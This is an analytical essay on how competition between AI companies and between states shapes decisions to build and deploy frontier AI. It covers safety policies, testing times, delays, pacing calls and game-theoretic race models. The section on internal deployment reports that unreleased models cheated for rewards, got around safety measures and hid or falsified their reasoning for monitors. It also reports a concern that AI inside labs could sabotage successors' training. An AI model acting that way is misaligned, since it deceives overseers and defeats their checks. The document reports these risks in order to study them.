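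Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb, since Hitler had decided against a programme in June 1942. German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. The American project kept growing and took 0.4% of national output in its peak year. Belfield thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The American monopoly lasted only four years because Soviet spies had learned so much from the project.

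In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why. Secrecy was only part of the reason the others stayed. One reader of Belfield's article points out that other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information, and suggests that people find it hard to abandon a project they have put years into, even when its original purpose disappears.

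Belfield's other main case is the missile race of the 1950s. The United States discovered that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union but did not slow down either.

Another reader accuses Belfield of hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb and a Nazi monopoly would have been terrible. Belfield agrees that the physicists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. A third reader objects that he chose cases in which people overestimated their rivals. He acknowledges that people have also underestimated them, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, but replies that he meant to give people an example to remember and did not claim that overestimates are more common.

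Even so, the cases show why a developer should find out what its rival is doing before it deploys. In the first example, the rival has a 60% chance of deploying, displacement is certain, and deploying blindly carries a 10% risk. If the developer could first learn whether the rival would deploy, it would need to deploy only 60% of the time, and the risk would fall to 6%. Belfield suggests watching where computing power goes, how much governments spend, and whether leading researchers stop publishing.

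Restraint is also unlikely to persuade a rival to hold back if the rival can't see it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet leadership assumed the Americans would cheat and, partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

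## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

The largest AI companies publish safety policies that set out when they would delay a model or add safeguards. This lets competitors know about a company's planned restraint in advance and respond to it. The policies are voluntary, and some now contain clauses about rivals that take less care.

### The pledge that Anthropic replaced

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company listed the safeguards each level of AI capability would need and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other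 companies did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The company's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on every developer and no single developer can remove it. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

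The new policy therefore has two lists. One contains measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and the other contains stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends security that would stop even attackers backed by leading states. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and keep logs of all its critical development work.

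This turns the argument about a less careful rival into company policy. But Anthropic does not quantify how much its own systems displace worse ones or how much its influence makes rivals safer.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Politicians had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, some safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had judged that nobody could currently secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable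 state hackers.

A monopolist would face most of these difficulties too, but it could let a slow trial finish before building its next model, and it could wait for better security to be developed. Anthropic expected its rivals to carry on while it waited, which made the difficulties a reason to drop the pledge.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, an article for Time, Perrigo (2026) quotes Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment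 that set off an alarm.

Both are probably right. A promise that a company can revise gives its rivals little assurance. But the company has to announce any revision and answer for it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and it can now continue despite a high industry-wide risk without changing its policy again.

If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing its work partly by the risk that others impose anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve the decision. The trust may be a weak check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support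 them.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would trigger a commitment by Anthropic. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
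| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

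The first promise applies when a rival is unlikely to overtake Anthropic, so waiting would do Anthropic little harm anyway, and it lapses when a rival gets close. The second is an offer to cooperate if everyone else does, which is sensible in a trust dilemma. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

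None of the three promises would make Anthropic wait when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when race pressure is greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic added what it called a clarification, stating that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the three promises and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. This does not oblige Anthropic to pause, but it makes it harder for the company to present continuing as the policy's default.

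Anthropic has changed the definition of "highly capable" more substantially. Under version 3.4, it reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automated research a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, doubling the rate would mean about an 81-fold improvement. Automation that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count, however much it sped up research.

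On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

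This may meet one of the two conditions in the table's first situation. The other requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If he is right, the first promise probably does not yet require Anthropic to wait.

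### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, but it allows OpenAI to weaken them if another developer releases a system with such capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

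Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest, because it applies only after a rival has actually released something dangerous. Google DeepMind gives no test for deciding that others have failed to follow. Anthropic promises to wait only when conditions are favourable, so it does not need to show that anyone has been careless.

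OpenAI's condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon gains little from a second model if the first one will already help. But each misaligned agent that a company deploys might seek power independently, so it would be hard to justify weaker safeguards on a second agent just because the first developer had been careless.

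Each of the three companies also judges for itself how its safeguards compare with its competitors', so two of them could each relax their safeguards because each believed the other was less careful. Regulators or independent auditors could make that comparison with less of a stake in the result, and Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to apply its recommendations.

### Shorter tests and faster launches

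AI companies' policies are easier to study than the decisions those policies are supposed to govern. Companies rarely explain why they chose a launch date, and a release that follows a rival's by a week may have been in preparation for months. Employees who were present provide better evidence, though many speak anonymously and some have quarrelled with the company.

Google's release of its first public chatbot, Bard, is one of the better-documented cases. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened Bard to the public the following March. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the head of Google's AI governance work had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. She replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior executives had chosen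 to release Bard as a limited experiment. Employees attributed the hurry to competition from ChatGPT. However, Bard had little ability to act, and its failures were mostly wrong answers.

OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to examine its model o3, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025). A person who tested the earlier GPT-4 had six months, and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

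The length of testing alone cannot settle that dispute. Suppose again that each month of testing halves a 10% chance of failure. Six months of testing would reduce it to about 0.2%, while one week would leave it at 8.5%. But if automated tests did a month's work every day, a week of them would achieve more than six months of the earlier testing. The risk depends on how many of the serious problems the shorter tests would find, and outsiders have no good measure of that. The GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that people need time to work out what to look for, and automation may not shorten that time much.

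The spread of personal agents in late 2026 is weaker evidence that competition drives deployment. OpenAI announced Dots within weeks of Meta's launch of Muse, and less than a day after delaying a newer model over safety concerns. Competition is a natural explanation for the timing, but a product like Dots takes time to build, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that Muse determined the launch date. OpenAI also had a much cheaper model by December, which could explain the wider release that month without rivalry.

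Dots also show that a developer can withhold its newest system while giving an older one access to email, calendars and payments. Carlsmith's argument depends on how much influence an agent has, so the decision to grant that access may matter as much as the decision to withhold the newest system. An older model that behaves well in a chat window may meet many unfamiliar situations once it works through a million people's accounts.

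### Models held back

Companies sometimes delay releases over safety concerns. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the largest version until November for fear of misuse. OpenAI had few close competitors at the time and no large business that depended on the release.

Anthropic reported in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude after ChatGPT had come out and the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic had avoided starting a commercial race, but once OpenAI had started one, continued restraint would have achieved less and had greater drawbacks.

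A company can also release a model to only a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also let Anthropic keep some of the commercial benefit of being first, so it gave up less than it would have by delaying the release entirely. Selected customers may still use an agent in ways its developer did not foresee, but the developer has fewer customers to monitor.

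*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports two decisions Anthropic made in November 2026. The company delayed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also delayed some launches by pausing the general release of new, finished frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.

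Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. These moves may slow its next models more than the six-week delay does, since those people will not be improving the models when training starts.

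If a rival is three months behind, a delay of six weeks gives up nearly half the lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares still rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours that the company could use AI to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay. Still, it counts against the idea that a company's share price automatically falls when it waits.

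Anthropic can also wait more easily than some of its competitors. By Mowshowitz's reading of the stock-market filing, it has $131 billion in cash and had a cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, was spending much more cash than it took in. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it cannot go long without revenue growth.

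The delay is the clearest recent case of a leading company slowing down while its rivals were free to continue. It also served Anthropic's own interests. Better security protects the company's property as well as the public, because a thief who copied the weights would get the model without paying to train it. The company also had a reputation to repair. On the day it joined the stock market, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In the waiting inequality, these considerations raise the value of the extra work, which makes waiting more attractive even to a company that cares only about its own position.

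### Deployment inside the company

A model kept inside the company that built it cannot help a criminal customer, but it can still do a great deal. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees thought the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, and others thought they should stop training new ones.

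The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. As the models improved, they got better at cheating to obtain rewards, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Mills does not name these sources, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But executives had expressed similar worries in public, and neither company denied there was a debate.

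An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In its safety policy, Anthropic says that sabotage by AI is most likely in the near term within the AI industry itself, because AI systems inside AI companies could influence how their successors are trained and falsify the evidence about their safety. Withholding a model from the public removes most of the risk of misuse but may leave most of the risk that a misaligned model will seek power.

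Competitive pressure also affects internal use differently from public release. A company that delays a launch loses sales, but if it stops using a model internally it loses research speed, which it may consider more important because its next model depends on that research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If executives believe that, they have a strong incentive to use a model for research while withholding it from customers over safety doubts. Competitors would find this hard to detect, and such secrecy can undermine joint pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

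Anthropic's rules only partly cover the risks of models used internally. The company must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. It may already be using the model when it makes that determination.

Anthropic has begun a small experiment with a stricter rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic is prepared to wait if its rivals have to wait too.

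### Calls to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would prefer a slower pace so that society could get the transition to advanced AI right. Amodei, on the same panel, also wanted more time, but said American companies could not slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed. He thought that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he and Hassabis could work out the rest between them.

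In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

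The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, but did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge could help in a trust dilemma. Schulman also said he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

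But signing requires almost no sacrifice. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down, so it would have the same reason to endorse a general call for pacing. The statement is good evidence that many people in the industry feel race pressure and dislike it, but much weaker evidence that their companies would hold back if they could still gain by cheating.

In September, Amodei followed with an essay that set out three steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recalls them: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. It did not commit to the second, which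 requires agreement from others. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while.

On 29 September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Accord does not limit the pace of development, so a company can comply fully and train its next model as fast as before, although an auditor who found a serious problem might cause a delay.

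In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for more. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, long before a public release. He still rejects a complete halt, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

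### Whether competition can also raise standards

Amodei thinks competition can make companies more responsible as well as more careless. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

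The history of safety policies partly supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later began to require similar ones. Copying worked best for measures that placed little burden on developers. Publishing a framework does not delay a model, but keeping an unconditional promise to pause might delay one for a year, and Anthropic has now dropped that promise. Anthropic's policy also promises an effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard only if the burden would be no greater than the competitor's.

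Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on other companies' standards if it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can raise standards from second place. If so, leading adds only some extra influence, which has to outweigh all the acceleration that leading causes. The reasons job candidates give may also be misleading, since people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices determined their choice.

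### What the companies did afterwards

Releases continued through the autumn. OpenAI announced Dots on the day of the Accord and released GPT-6.2 Sol in November, the same month Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

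Most of the executives had said they wanted everyone to slow down and had never offered to do it alone, so releasing models after signing these statements does not show that they were insincere. But a company with no intention of slowing down under any agreement could have signed the same statements and released the same models.

Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company gave something up. In late October, Mowshowitz read its filing as a refusal to slow frontier development on its own. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run, though no one else had committed to do the same. This was more restraint than it had promised investors and more than its written policy appears to have required. But the restraint is small, Anthropic can end it at any time, and the company has unusually large reserves.

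EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned, in a roadmap of 19 October, to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027. At about the same time, the company will have to decide whether its next model is ready to train or whether to extend a delay that binds none of its competitors.

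## How rivalry between states reaches the decision to deploy

A government, unlike Anthropic, could make every AI company in its country wait. Suppose that a developer that runs an extra test has a 30% chance of losing its lead, with 25 points from American rivals and 5 from Chinese ones. In the earlier example, the developer valued the test at 12 and keeping its lead at 60, so the expected loss from waiting was 18 and it deployed. If American law required every American developer to run the test, only the Chinese rivals could overtake it. The expected loss would fall to 3, and the developer would wait.

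The government would then have to worry about the remaining 5%. When one American company takes customers from another, the country loses little, but the U.S. government may see a Chinese lead as a threat to the country's income, military power or independence. So rivalry between states can affect a launch even though neither government sets the date.

### Rules, contracts and public money

Rivalry between states affects deployment most directly when it leads governments to decline to impose a delay. On 14 September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes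 the administration's earlier promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. An administration that dislikes regulation might have refused even without a rival. Other American politicians disagree with it, and Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements.

Governments also buy agents. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents for military work. Suppose such a contract adds 50 to the value of success in the earlier example, and a company that comes second loses all 50. V rises from 100 to 150 and F from 60 to 110. Testing is now worth 0.06 × 250 = 15, and waiting is the better choice only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 14%, down from 20%.

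In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese commentary on AI competition and governance, Zhou (2026) cites foreign press reports that the US military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou adds that the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", and sees a conflict inside the US government over who controls AI. A government that wants AI for military use can therefore put pressure on a developer both by offering a large contract and by shutting the company out.

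Public money can speed up deployment even when no government orders developers to hurry, because a developer with more computing power can train and run more agents. The European Union has a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres. In the United States, Zhou reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle of the government's choosing. A government with such a stake would profit from successful launches and so have another reason not to delay them.

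Companies cite foreign rivals when they argue against rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that burdensome state laws could benefit China, and proposed a voluntary federal partnership in their place. In an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both companies would gain from lighter rules whatever China did, so their statements are weak evidence of what China intends.

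A law that binds only American developers does nothing to slow Chinese ones, but how much that matters depends on how long the law delays the Americans. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, usually trail the leading models by three to seven months. One six-week test would shorten that lead without ending it, but four in a row could use up nearly all of a six-month lead if Chinese developers ran none.

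### Deploying before anyone understands the technology

A state may itself also want to use a new technology that is still dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine what they and others call the "break-in period", the time just after a new capability appears, when mistakes are most likely. During the Second World War, they note, the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets, and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

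In the model, two states race for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may gain a level in each round. At level 3, a state can use the technology safely. Before then, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or (at level 2) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e is enmity. Since e is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

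Suppose that both states have reached level 2 and neither deploys. Each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects −e/2. If one of them tries the safer version early, the attempt ends the race with probability w, which includes a probability d of disaster. Trying is better than waiting if

w × e/2 > d

If w is 50% and d is 5%, both states can wait for mastery as long as enmity is no higher than 0.2. Above that, each would rather take the risk than leave the outcome to chance.

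A state that is behind has more reason to gamble, since it will probably lose if it waits. Its technology is also more dangerous, because it understands that technology less well. The table gives invented figures for a single attempt, on the assumptions that a state that is behind is certain to lose if it waits, and that an attempt that neither succeeds nor causes a disaster leaves its position unchanged.

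| State | Enmity | Chance of success | Chance of disaster | Value of waiting | Value of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, capable laggard | 0.6 | 40% | 11% | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Less hostile, capable laggard | 0.2 | 40% | 11% | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Hostile, weak laggard | 0.6 | 4% | 11% | −0.60 | −0.62 |
| Hostile state that has caught up | 0.6 | 50% | 1% | −0.30 | −0.16 |

Only the hostile, capable laggard deploys at an 11% risk. If it catches up, it still deploys, but it can now get the same performance at a 1% risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, close rivals who know each other's capabilities are the most dangerous. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, however, Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard holds back until it catches up, so closing the gap increases the danger.

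The leader may take more risk too. If it waits while the first laggard in the table makes its attempt, its expected loss is 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.35. It would do better to deploy a system that had an 11% chance of causing disaster and otherwise won the race immediately. So a cautious leader may deploy early because it expects its rival to be reckless.

Making the technology safer can increase the danger of disaster in this model, though lowering enmity never does. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, the states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can both hold back until the state that is behind catches up, and then use the safer version. A calculation from their figures shows that cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about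 4% to 17%. Safety improvements have this effect less often at high enmity, because the states would deploy the dangerous version anyway.

The model applies better to a military system that could settle a contest than to an office assistant. It also leaves out the possibility that a state slows its research or signs an agreement. But it shows when a technological gap is most dangerous, which matters for American policy towards China.

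### A decisive lead or the threat of sabotage

The model gives some support to people who want the United States to keep a decisive lead. Risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that gambling is pointless. A lead also doesn't depend on trusting anybody, and Aschenbrenner expects a large one to give the United States time for safety work. Limits on sales of advanced chips to China are meant to preserve that lead.

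A policy that keeps China only slightly behind could instead make it a hostile rival that is still capable. Zhou reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tested in July 2026, which suggests that China is not about to give up. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules. They also doubt that the current administration would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner assumes it would.

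Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe the threat of sabotage in more detail and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction". If a project came close to giving its owner lasting control, rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack data centres. A state that expected this would see little to gain from trying to dominate.

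Whether the threat works depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and what happens afterwards. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and a failed attempt at −50. If rivals have a chance s of wrecking the project, the attempt is worth 100(1 − s) − 50s, so the threat deters the state only if s is above two-thirds. If failure would mean a war that the state values at −400, any chance above 20% is enough. But the rivals would suffer in that war too, which makes their threat harder to believe.

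Critics see this as the main weakness of the proposal. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, although they think either might risk war if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on the danger such a project would pose. James Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces, because the attacker could never test its plan and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. Karl Mueller in effect replies that a state may attack because it believes its rival is about to gain that ability, even if it is wrong.

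A state that is behind would feel less pressure to race if it could credibly threaten to sabotage the leader's project, because it could stop the leader without overtaking it. But the same threat might lead a state close to success to hide its project or deploy early, since every month of testing would give its rival another month to attack.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues for moving faster. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a quick and open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open, but competition gives both states reasons to be secretive.

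### Why racing may endanger the racer

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the main assumptions of those who want to race to build superintelligence, but argues that they are reasons not to race. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that states care most about their own survival. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the United States finished it. If Chinese spies could steal the technology, the United States would lose its lead, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack.

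Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, expect the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead to make loss of control more likely. They also fear that the few people in charge of an obedient system could use it against their own country's institutions and end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

They do describe a case in which a state would still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. Racing then looks safer. But if the American project also has a 10% chance of provoking a major war and a 5% chance of ending in a seizure of power at home, the chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. The project then carries a 23% risk, compared with 20% for holding back, so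 holding back becomes the better choice.

In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because each state values peace at 10 and victory at only 2. A government that valued victory at 9 would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

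Their argument is effective against people who expect AI to bring a sudden and decisive military advantage. People who want a lead for economic reasons, or who expect AI to spread gradually, don't share that assumption, which is what makes the race so dangerous. Most decisions to deploy agents are made for economic reasons or in the expectation of gradual change.

Katzke and Futerman believe states could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, think military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to keep military and civilian AI apart, for instance by using different hardware for each. The Pentagon's contracts with makers of general-purpose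 models support their description of the problem. An agreement might still cover the largest training projects, but it would be much harder for one to limit what agents do after deployment.

### What China is racing for

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China wants superintelligence, although both the case for a lead and the warning against a race usually assume it does. They find little public sign that China is trying to build it before the United States does, and neither country has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

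China's government puts great weight on getting AI into use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China also set up a 60-billion-yuan national fund for AI in January 2025. An adoption target can push officials and businesses to deploy agents early even if nobody believes a foreign rival is about to win.

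Chinese companies also publish model weights that a state seeking a monopoly would want to keep secret. Zhou points out that the makers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 have all done so, and that their models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones. This looks more like an attempt to win users than a bid for a decisive advantage. But it doesn't show what the companies or the government would do with a model that had great military value.

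The aims of Chinese laboratories may be closer to those of their American rivals than official Chinese policy is. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

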